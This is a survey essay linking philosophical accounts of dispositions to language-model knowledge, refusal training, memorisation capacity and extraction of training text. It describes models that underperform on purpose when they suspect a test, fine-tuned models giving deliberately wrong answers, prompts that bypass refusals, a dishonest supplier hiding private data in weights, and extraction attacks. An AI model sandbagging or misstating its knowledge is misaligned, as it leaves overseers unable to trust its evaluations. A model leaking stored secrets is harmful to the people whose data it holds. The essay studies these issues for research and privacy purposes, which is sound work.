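Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, and that this is different from being disposed to break when struck, which the packed glass is not. Lewis replies to this kind of defence with a story about a sorcerer who likes one particular glass and will cast a spell to protect it if anyone strikes it. Until then the sorcerer does nothing, so the glass is exactly like the others from the same production line. If those are fragile, it is hard to see how this one could not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points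 out that the same reasoning causes trouble for Lewis's own treatment of packing, since an unpacked copy of the packed glass is disposed to break.

### Hidden instructions, tests and fine-tuning

These philosophers were writing about glasses and wires. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a content filter as masking a model's ability. But the comparisons with finks and mimickers below extend the philosophers' terms to cases they did not discuss.

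A hidden instruction is probably the closest match to packing. Suppose the company leaves the original weights unchanged but inserts "never discuss private individuals" before every user's question. The model then declines to say where Mira Holt was born, while a copy of the same weights running without the instruction answers "Turku". The two copies are intrinsically identical, so by Lewis's reasoning about the sorcerer's glass, they have the same dispositions, and the instruction only masks the disposition to answer "Turku".

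A filter that deletes finished text is slightly different, because the model has already written "Turku" by the time the filter acts. The filter blocks the power to tell the user. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability and loses only the ability to use it in that deployment. The model and filter together lack the ability altogether. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, makes the same distinction for packed glasses. The wrapping masks the fragility of the glass, while the glass and wrapping together are not disposed to break.

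Turyn also distinguishes masking from chance. A fair coin that lands heads still had a disposition to land tails half the time, and nothing masked it. Likewise, if a model gives "Turku" a probability of 0.30 and a single sample comes out as "Helsinki", nothing has been masked. A mask makes the response less likely but not necessarily impossible. If the hidden instruction lowers the probability of "Turku" from 0.30 to 0.01, it is still a mask even in the one conversation in a hundred where the model answers "Turku".

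A model that behaves differently when it detects a test only partly resembles Martin's wire, because a test doesn't normally change the weights, and a disposition that rests on them remains even when the model's output doesn't show it. A closer match would be a service that passes any question about a private individual to a different model, so that asking the question replaces the model the tester wanted to examine. A test can also remove a disposition if we consider the dispositions of a single conversation instead of those of the weights, because the words of the test change the activations and therefore what the model would say next.

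Fine-tuning that teaches the tested answer acts like a mimicker. A tester who concludes that the earlier weights contained a birthplace supplied by the second team's data makes the same mistake as someone who concludes that styrofoam is fragile. The electro-fink is a closer match, however, because the new weights actually have the disposition, just as the dead wire actually becomes live. A search engine that finds her biography and pastes it into the prompt is a purer mimicker, since the weights still lack the fact afterwards.

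Lewis's revised analysis excludes all these cases by requiring that the thing already have a complete causal basis before the test. This has much the same effect as subtracting what a method of extraction supplies, but it gives less credit for partial information. In the example of the 1,024 towns, a hint narrowed the choice to 16, which left 4 of the 10 bits to find. The model then gave the right town a probability of 1/2, so 1 bit was still missing and the weights got credit for 3. On Lewis's analysis, a model that can name the town only with the hint is not disposed to name it when asked without the hint, although it may be disposed to do so when given the hint.

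### When the refusal is in the same weights

The main weakness in comparing refusal training to packing is that packing is outside the glass, whereas refusal training changes the same weights that may hold the birthplace. Lewis's argument from perfect copies no longer works, because every perfect copy of the refusing model also refuses. The original model answers, but it has different weights, and Harding and Sharadin count a model before and after fine-tuning as two models.

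Lewis's revised analysis doesn't help either, because it implies that this model is not disposed to state the birthplace when asked. Whatever in the weights favours the answer Turku stays there while the model processes the question, but the model still refuses.

Philosophers disagree about whether a mask or a fink can be intrinsic to the thing whose disposition it interferes with. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, describes the dispute between Randolph Clarke, who thinks it can, and Choi, who thinks it can't. Clarke imagines a strong man with a bodily condition that drains his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke also gives the example of a childhood game of American football in which he broke free with the ball, ran for the goal and dropped it. He had the power to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball while running masked it.

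Choi replies that this view implies that things have absurd dispositions. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust, and it avoids rusting only because it quickly forms a protective layer of oxide. If an intrinsic property can mask a disposition, then aluminium is disposed to rust and its oxide layer masks that disposition. Similarly, a healthy bird would be disposed to fall out of the sky, and its ability to fly would mask that disposition. Choi doubts that anyone can find a principled way to accept the example of the strong man and reject that of the bird.

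Kittle argues that a disposition isn't fully defined until we specify the circumstances. A metallurgist may sort metal rods by whether they break when dropped at 10 to 20 kelvin, close to absolute zero. A rod on her kitchen table already has the disposition to break at that temperature, even though it isn't disposed to break at room temperature. Similarly, a bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum. Dispositions also differ in strength. A player who scores on only 30 per cent of attempts might still count as able to score. Giving one thing two opposed dispositions is absurd only if both are strong and their circumstances are the same, or one set of circumstances falls within the other.

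This means we can't say that the refusing model both reliably refuses and reliably states the birthplace when a user asks plainly. But it may also be disposed to complete "Mira Holt was born in" with "Turku". This disposition applies in different circumstances, so we can attribute it to the model without appealing to masks.

Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, argues that Kittle's distinction fails, and Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, proposes another test meant to avoid Choi's absurd cases. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, deny that a person has a masked disposition to follow a rule when some of what interferes is fairly permanent and part of the person. On the other side, *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that anyone who believes in masks and thinks that ordinary dispositions are intrinsic should accept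 intrinsic masks too. Turyn mentions drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with what a person can do. Choi (2019), in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, still describes the debate as ongoing.

Choi's position implies that a model that refuses however the question is worded has no disposition to state the birthplace when asked. At most, further training could easily give it one. Clarke's position allows that the model has the power and that its own refusal masks it, as long as the weights still contain whatever would otherwise produce the answer. The refusals alone don't show whether the weights still contain it.

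The disagreement affects how we describe a model, but not what we predict it will do. Both sides can accept that a user who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them will recover the town, if that is what happens. The description matters when, for example, a company tells Mira Holt that its model "cannot" disclose her birthplace. Choi's view would let the company say this even though the information is in a published file, which seems a good reason not to base privacy claims on what a model is disposed to say.

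If refusal can come and go while the rest of the model stays the same, it looks more like drunkenness than like aluminium's skin. Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think that ordinary refusal training produces refusal of this kind. The training changes the weights much less than the original training did, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the earlier model's outputs. Further fine-tuning easily undoes the refusal, and some prompts get around it. Experiments that alter the weights, including attempts at unlearning, can test whether this holds for particular facts.

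### How strongly a model is disposed

One glass can be more fragile than another, and David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's definition of a disposition allows for such degrees. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, $x$ is disposed to $M$ in $C$ if and only if $x$ would $M$ in a suitable proportion of $C$-cases. Each $C$-case is a situation specified in every relevant detail, such as the height of the fall and the hardness of the floor. The larger the proportion of cases in which a glass would break, the more fragile it is.

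Masks and finks then need no special treatment. A packed glass is still fragile because the cases of striking it include many without packing. Likewise, a model under a hidden instruction is still disposed to answer "Turku" if the cases include enough conversations without the instruction. But a refusal in the weights is present in every case. If the model refuses every possible prompt, the proportion of cases in which it answers "Turku" is zero, so under this definition the disposition is gone, as Choi holds.

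Real refusals are rarely so complete, and when they are partial, the strength of the disposition depends on how we weight the cases. Suppose the refusing model never answers the plain question but completes the unfinished sentence correctly in 60 per cent of runs. If 2 in 100 curious users type the unfinished sentence and the rest ask plainly, 1.2 per cent of them will learn the birthplace. If a determined attacker uses the unfinished sentence in half of all attempts, 30 per cent of the attempts will succeed. With the same network weights, the disposition to reveal the birthplace is 25 times as strong over the attacker's prompts as over the curious users' prompts.

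The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this weighting as a serious difficulty, along with the problem of comparing proportions of infinite sets. The second problem is milder for a language model, because its limited vocabulary and maximum prompt length make the number of possible prompts finite. But counting them all equally would be useless, because nearly all are gibberish and some contain the answer. A tester has to choose realistic prompts that don't supply the fact.

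What proportion counts as "suitable" also depends on the purpose. We call someone irascible if they lose their temper half the time, but few people would say that a model knows the capital of France if it names the right city half the time. If a model reveals a private telephone number in one answer out of a hundred, that may be far too often. Barbara Vetter's account is similar but leaves the stimulus out of the definition, so a thing's disposition to break depends on how easily it can break, by whatever means. This fits the privacy case well, since it makes little difference to Mira Holt which question someone used to get her address.

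### Being able to and trying to

A low proportion of correct answers may mean that a model can't do something or that it usually does something else. Harding and Sharadin distinguish these cases with a conditional analysis of model abilities. On their account, a model can do a task if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, such as a prompt format and a method of choosing words.

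They use "trying" in a sense that doesn't require a mind. A model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They suggest a behavioural test in which the output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is correct, but it stays at 57 when the user replaces 23 with 24, so the model wasn't trying to add. In the Mira Holt example, the town the model outputs should change when the tester substitutes another person's name, and stay the same when the tester rewords the question.

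To evaluate a model, they discard the outputs that are not attempts and score the rest. If the refusing model declines 990 of 1,000 questions and gives the right birthplace for the other ten, its score is perfect. They warn, however, against relying on a narrow range of attempts. On this account, refusal training usually leaves abilities intact and reduces how often the model tries to use them.

A model that never tries is a problem for this account. It makes no attempts that could be scored, but the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that perfect refusal training had removed the ability, and they aren't sure that the conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little. Conditional accounts of human ability have the same problem with people who would succeed if they tried but can't bring themselves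 to try. One amendment they consider requires some other action that the model is reasonably likely to perform and by which it would do the task. For instance, the refusing model might write a short biography of Mira Holt that mentions Turku. Under this amendment, the model lacks the ability if there is no such action.

A model that withholds information by lying is a harder case. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to give a fixed wrong town for each person's birthplace, such as "Oulu" for Mira Holt. Its answers change with the name but not with the wording of the question, so it passes the behavioural test for trying. Because every answer is wrong, a tester would conclude that it is unable to name the towns, even if its weights still hold all of them. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour does not always settle which explanation is best and that a tester may need to look inside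 the model. The same difficulty arises with models that suspect a test and underperform on purpose.

They also suggest that fine-tuning can give indirect evidence about the earlier model. If a little further training is enough to produce an ability, the model probably had it already, and the amount of computing required might measure how hard it was to bring out. This inference is reasonable for a complex skill like programming but much less safe for a single fact, because one short training example can teach the model the entire fact with very little computing.

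### Stored answers and answers worked out on the spot

An adult who learned at school that 7 + 8 = 15 believes it even while asleep. The same adult has probably never considered whether 4,817 + 2,965 = 7,782, but would agree after a short calculation. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes these cases in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). The first is a dispositional belief, which is already formed and stored in memory. The second is only a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief that does not exist yet. Asking the adult for the two sums won't distinguish the cases, since the adult answers both correctly.

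A model that answers "Turku" when asked where Mira Holt was born may be retrieving something that training put into its weights. If someone asks whether she was born in the same country as the composer Jean Sibelius, the model may have to combine two facts that no training document put together. If we counted every conclusion the model could reach as part of its weights' contents, those contents would be enormous. Copyright and privacy questions depend mostly on what the weights already store. Safety testers also have to consider what the model can work out when asked, because a dangerous recipe is just as dangerous whether the model stored it or derived it.

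The distinction is harder to apply to models than to people, because a model computes even the answers that look like plain retrieval. Researchers could investigate by changing what the model has learned about Sibelius and seeing whether its answer about the two birthplaces changes too.

Some philosophers think that belief is itself a disposition, or a collection of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that to believe something is to be disposed, in the right circumstances, to act as if it were true. Such a disposition would show itself in many ways, just as a fragile glass can break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. A model that names the river in Mira Holt's home town but refuses to name the town shows part of the pattern of dispositions. Eric Schwitzgebel, who also includes dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences,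 regards anything with only part of the pattern as a borderline believer.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that some AI systems have beliefs according to dispositional theories that leave out consciousness. Their main examples are language agents, programs that give a language model a written memory and goals. But the belief they attribute to such an agent is a sentence in its memory file, which the model reads like any other text. Their argument is therefore weaker support for beliefs held in the weights, although they note that under many of these theories, much simpler systems would have beliefs.

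### Information without knowledge

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that what people can learn from a model does not by itself show what the model knows. We can learn the meaning of a word from a dictionary and find out which animals passed by from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Likewise, a model's internal states might contain the relevant information without being knowledge.

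They add that even if a model's internal states represent the world, those states may not be beliefs. A false belief is defective because it is false, but something imagined can be false without being defective. The original training of a language model rewards only accurate prediction of text, so an internal state that represented the world wrongly but helped to predict the text would be doing what it was supposed to do. They think fine-tuning can change this when human raters reward truthful answers, because representing the world correctly then becomes part of what the internal states are supposed to do.

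This answer works better for facts that a model outputs than for facts that it contains but does not output. If the model learned Mira Holt's birthplace in its original training, and fine-tuning rewarded it only for refusing to mention her, then the state that stores the birthplace has never contributed to a truthful answer about her. On their account, it is doubtful whether that state has become a belief.

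*Representation in large language models* (2025) addresses part of the objection by arguing that representations often drive a model's behaviour, against the suggestion that the model works like a giant look-up table. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes a more specific proposal, based on Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match the rule, and it has explicit knowledge if it consults a written statement of the rule. Tacit knowledge lies between these and requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour and that we can describe as standing for the fact or rule.

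This separates a model from the snow, because nothing the snow does depends on which animal made the tracks. It also excludes the secret archive in the last bits of Llama 2's weights, because no step of the model's computation depends on the archive. As evidence, Budding cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's record of where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model's other answers about the tower changed to match. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and acknowledges a dispute over whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, since a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to express it.

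Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid the question of what belief really is and test whether attributing beliefs helps to predict what a model does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 different questions. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the assumption is

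$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are fixed for each question and $z$ varies from case to case. This allows a model to be more cautious about some questions than others, but a stronger belief must always push a given decision in the same direction.

They estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the capable models, the method also worked on kinds of question that were not used to fit it. These models' dispositions fit together roughly as dispositional theories of belief require.

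The result is less informative about facts stored in weights, because the beliefs concerned material in the prompt, either the patient's details or the transcript of the game. When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason first and then questioned separate copies that shared the same reasoning, they found that its beliefs had shifted during the reasoning, so a belief may be specific to one conversation rather than a general property of the weights. They also infer $z$ entirely from the model's outputs. A model that consistently answered and bet as though Mira Holt came from Helsinki would count as believing it, even if a probe on its activations ranked Turku first.

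## Training models on planted information

When a commercial model answers "Turku" to a question about Mira Holt, nobody outside the company can tell whether it learned this from one sentence about her, from dozens, or from a web page containing the same question. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model only on data they made up. They then know every fact in the data, how often and in what words each one appears, and how many bits it takes to write down.

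### Random strings

Morris and colleagues used data with no patterns at all. They took a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and made strings of 64, choosing every token at random. Each token takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits to record, so a string takes 704. Having seen a million of these strings is no help in predicting the next one. If a trained model gives a training string a code length below 704 bits, the saving can only be information about that particular string. For a set of $N$ strings, the total stored is

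$$M = 704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i)$$

where $L(x_i)$ is the code length of string $i$ under the trained model.

They trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. A model stored a small set completely, so at first $M$ grew in step with the data. Past a certain size it levelled off. One model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings, however many more strings were in the set. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. (The papers call weights "parameters", so their unit is bits per parameter.)

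The measured capacity is a lower limit on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of the weights from the original 16 bits to 32, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

Ordinary text does have patterns, so Morris and colleagues subtract what their reference model can already predict. If the trained model gives a passage the probability $P(x)$ and the reference model gives it $P_{\text{ref}}(x)$, what they call unintended memorisation is

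$$\text{mem}_U(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

The rest of the model's information about the passage is generalisation. With random strings, the best possible reference gives every string the same probability, so all of the model's information about them is memorisation.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from the web, removing duplicates and using a larger model trained on much more text as the reference. As the training set grew, memorisation rose and then fell. The models began to predict unseen text better at about the point where the training set exceeded their capacity. One explanation, which Morris and colleagues favour, is that a model without room to store passages separately has to store what they have in common.

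The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the rest. With very small training sets, it always did. With the largest, it succeeded about as often on unseen passages as on training passages, so those successes came from general prediction. Some models trained on sets of intermediate size reproduced none of their training passages, yet their weights held enough information to distinguish those passages from new ones. The probabilities these models assigned separated the two groups with a score of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5.

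### Invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with facts instead of random strings. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. Recording these choices takes 47.6 bits per person. They then wrote the facts out in English, picking each sentence from about 50 templates and shuffling the order, so that the same facts would appear in new words every time.

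The capacity measure counts only the code length of the names and the facts. It excludes phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" because they aren't knowledge about anyone. When the training data stated each fact 1,000 times, models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 repetitions, they reached about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits caused almost no loss of capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

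The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter comes at least partly from what each team counts. Random strings contain only the bits being measured. A model trained on biographies of invented people also has to learn which words introduce a birthplace and how to spell 300 universities, but Allen-Zhu and Li don't count that information. When they used only one fixed biography per person, measured capacity fell slightly, which they attributed to the model also storing sentence structure.

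The length of training may matter too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step, so a model trained on 36,000 strings saw each one more than 50,000 times. Models trained on their two largest sets, of 4 and 8 million strings, saw each string only about 500 and 250 times, and ended up storing about a fifth and almost a half less than usual. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more than 1,000 repetitions would help with their biographies. Nobody has trained models on both strings and biographies using the same procedure, so it is unclear how much each cause contributes.

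### Newer measurements, and a billion weights

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per weight. They trained tiny transformers (the networks behind nearly all current language models), with roughly 5,000 to 20,000 weights, to learn random labels for random groups of four tokens. The figure counts only the information in the labels, although a model must also learn to tell the groups apart. Song and Ye also used strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both tend to discourage memorisation. Song and Ye present the figure as what their models achieved under these settings, not as the most the design could store.

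In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-string test to adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed, and people often share it as a separate file. A small model stored 3.95 bits per weight when all its weights were trained, close to Morris and colleagues' figure for 32-bit weights. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, depending on their size and which part of the network they modified.

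A result from Tan and colleagues shows how a measurement based on output probabilities can miss capacity. An adapter attached to a network of random, untrained weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight. The network couldn't give any token a probability above about 2 per cent, whatever the adapter did, and this limited how far code lengths could fall. After they added a single trainable number that scaled the network's final scores, the same kind of adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight.

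For a model with a billion weights, 3.6 bits per weight comes to 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. With 16-bit weights the model's file takes up 2 gigabytes, so this is a little under a quarter of it. The other figures work out as follows:

| Measurement | Bits per weight | A billion weights would store | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 450 MB | 5.1 million strings |
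| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 MB | 40 million people |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 125 MB | 20 million people |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | 2.0 to 3.4 | 250 to 425 MB | 2.8 to 4.8 million strings |
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 98 MB | 115 million labels |

The numbers of people include about 2 or 3 bits each for recording which of 160 million possible names are in use.

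These capacities are small compared with the text that real models train on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. Its whole file is about 32 gigabytes, so no method could extract all of the training text from it. But a single work takes up very little space. If an ordinary compressor reduces a novel to a million bits, a billion weights could hold 3,600 novels of that size, provided they stored nothing else. So we can't tell from a model's capacity alone whether it has memorised a particular book.

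Tan and colleagues also planted secrets while fine-tuning a model to answer questions about personnel records. Some of the secrets were random eight-digit numbers, which take 26.4 bits each. When a number appeared once in the training set and training made three passes through the set, the adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of it. With the other 21.9 bits missing, the model would output the number with a probability of about one in four million. A tester who asked for it would almost certainly never see it, even though the adapter had reduced the possibilities from about 90 million to the equivalent of 4 million. With 16 copies in the training set, the adapter stored 23.8 bits.

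That was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct answer. They also tried a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward. With this method, the model stored none of the secrets. It never generated a planted eight-digit number, so training had no correct answer to reward.

### From small models to large ones

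Most of these models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and random strings are very different from web text. Morris and colleagues did test one consequence of their results on a larger model. They used small models to derive a formula that predicts, from capacity and training set size, how well someone could tell training passages from new ones. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and three sizes of training set, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

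In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 questions about real facts, from well-known to very obscure, to 93 models of known size, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of weights. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. This would be expected if storing facts takes a number of weights that better training methods can't reduce. However, Li counted correct answers rather than bits, so the result can't show whether the limit is 1, 2 or 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained to refuse also score lower than their knowledge would allow, in some cases by tens of percentage points.

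Real training data are also much messier than planted data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies that the model saw 100 times with seven times as much text about other invented people, nearly all of whom appeared at most once. The model's capacity for the repeated biographies fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of every repeated biography reduced the drop to a factor of 2, apparently because the model learned which text was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's name at the top of a page could have the same effect. The figure of 2 bits per weight is best read as what a model can store when nearly all its training text is worth storing. A fact that appears only a few times among the billions of web pages used to train a commercial model is probably much less likely to be stored.

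### Reciting a fact without being able to answer

The measurements so far show how much a model stores, but not whether the model can use that information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote one six-sentence biography for each, always with the facts in the same order. They then trained a model on the biographies until, when continuing them, it predicted the start of each fact correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

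They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the other half. During fine-tuning, the model learned what a question looks like and what kind of answer to give. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the people in the test, so any correct answers beyond lucky guesses had to come from the original training.

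The model answered 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Birth dates were the exception at 33 per cent, and they were also the only fact that came straight after the person's name. A larger model, with 682 million weights and 1,350 passes over the biographies, did no better, and neither did any of the many fine-tuning settings they tried. What made the difference was the wording of the original training text:

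| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained simple probes to predict each fact from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer correctly only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always right from the start of the biography, before the text had stated any of the facts. Probes that saw only a person's name gave similar results, and their accuracy closely matched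 the model's accuracy on questions.

So in the second model the name alone was enough to bring up the employer. The first model seems to have learned something more like "whoever was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works at Meta". Because a question supplies only the name, it doesn't give the network what it needs to bring up the employer. (The "reversal curse", in which a model can state a fact in one direction but not the other, is a related failure.)

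The amount of information that compression theory attributes to the weights depends on the prompt. Naming one of the 263 possible employers takes about 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li chose the employer independently of the other facts, so the first four sentences of a biography contain no information about it. The weights therefore supply all 8 bits when the model completes the biography correctly, but almost none when the prompt is the plain question. The information is in the weights in both cases, but a tester who only asks questions will miss it.

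Allen-Zhu and Li's later capacity measurements show the same thing for whole models. A model trained on one fixed biography per person still stored nearly 2 bits per weight, although it would be able to answer questions about almost none of those facts. Two models can store about the same number of bits about the same people even when one answers nearly every question about them and the other fails.

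They describe the facts in the first model as nearly impossible to extract by fine-tuning, but they required the model to answer immediately. It could probably still give the employer if it first wrote out the whole biography, because the name leads reliably to the birth date and each sentence leads to the next. If so, the model is disposed to state the employer, but only when it recites the biography first. A test made up of plain questions would not reveal that a model like this had Mira Holt's address, but the model would output the address once someone had it recite the right page.

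Training on questions earlier also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. In another experiment, they kept a single biography for each person in one group and added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the first group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their biographies had not changed and the fine-tuning included no questions about them. When a language model wrote the biographies in a more natural style, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent.

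The celebrity result suggests that a commercial model may be able to answer questions about someone it read about only once. Its training text includes millions of varied passages about other people, which may teach it to attach facts to names. But adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect in the experiment. The added text had to resemble the biographies, so a model may still store obscure facts it read in an unusual format without being able to answer questions about them.

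### Data hidden on purpose

The gap between what a model stores and what it uses is widest when someone creates it deliberately. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a dishonest supplier of training software. A hospital, for example, might use the software to train a model on its private records, check that the model is accurate, and publish it. The supplier never sees the records but wants to recover them from the model.

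If the supplier can download the weights, the simplest method is to overwrite the last few bits of each weight with the secret data, as in the earlier example of an archive inside Llama 2. A less obvious method adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, so that the weights gradually come to encode the secret, for example with a positive weight for 1 and a negative weight for 0. Song and colleagues used one of these methods to build a text classifier that leaked 70 per cent of its 10,000 training documents.

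Another method works even if the supplier can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The software adds meaningless images to the training data, such as a black square with one lit pixel, and gives them labels that, in order, encode the secret. The supplier later submits the same images and reads the secret from the answers. Song and colleagues used this method on a model that classified faces as male or female. Each answer revealed one bit, and they reconstructed 17 complete photographs from the model's training data. In all of these experiments, the models were practically as accurate at their intended task as models trained normally.

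These models contain the secret data by any measure of stored information. The supplier can recover the data with a short program that lists the images and decodes the answers. Because the same program would work for any other secret, subtracting its contribution still leaves nearly all of the recovered information attributed to the weights.

It is much less clear that the models know anything about the secret. Data in the last bits of the weights fail Budding's test for tacit knowledge because, like the archive in Llama 2, they cause almost none of the model's behaviour. The signs of the weights do affect what the model computes. But the model would classify about as well if they encoded a different secret, so the information they encode about the training data plays no part in its answers.

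The face classifier is a harder case because something in its weights causes it to output the secret when given suitable inputs. It labels one black square "male" and the next "female". But those labels form a photograph only under the supplier's code. The model doesn't use them to recognise the person, and only the order in which the supplier presents the squares connects one label to the next. At most, the model has learned which label goes with which square, much as someone could memorise a long list of noughts and ones without knowing that it encoded a picture.

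## Getting training text back out of a model

The usual way to attempt extraction is to give a model the start of a passage and check whether it continues in the author's words, as someone who owns a novel could do to test whether the model has stored a page of it. In the standard version, a tester takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix), and counts a success only if greedy decoding produces the other 50 (the suffix) exactly. Fifty tokens are a little under 40 English words.

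A single greedy attempt can understate or overstate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage when sampled. Suppose the model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.999 each, but gives the remaining one 0.4 and a wrong token in its place 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token and fails, although sampling would produce the exact passage about 38% of the time. If every correct token instead has a probability of 0.87, greedy decoding produces the passage every time, but sampling produces it only about once in a thousand attempts.

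### One attempt and many

If one sampled attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the tester repeats it with the same prompt and settings, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. Three thousand attempts raise it to 95 per cent.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate $p$ without making repeated attempts. They run the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, a version of Meta's first Llama model gave the exact suffix a probability of 35 per cent, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average. The method requires access to the token probabilities, so it suits models with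 published weights.

A model that reproduces a passage only once in a thousand attempts can still store most of the information in it. A probability of 0.001 corresponds to a code length of $-\log_2 0.001$, or about 10 bits. Fifty words of unfamiliar text, at 3 bits each, take about 150 bits, and a model would produce them by chance about once in $10^{45}$ attempts. The weights have therefore supplied about 140 bits, after subtracting the 10 bits that the tester supplies by picking the right answer out of a thousand.

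### Prompts shorter than the text

A prompt can also supply the text itself, as when a tester types "Repeat after me" followed by a paragraph.

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) propose a test that excludes this. A text counts as memorised only if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model produce it exactly. The test is adversarial because the tester may search for the most effective prompt, including gibberish that no ordinary user would type. If a 10-token prompt yields a 50-token passage, the compression ratio is 5, and any ratio above 1 counts as memorisation.

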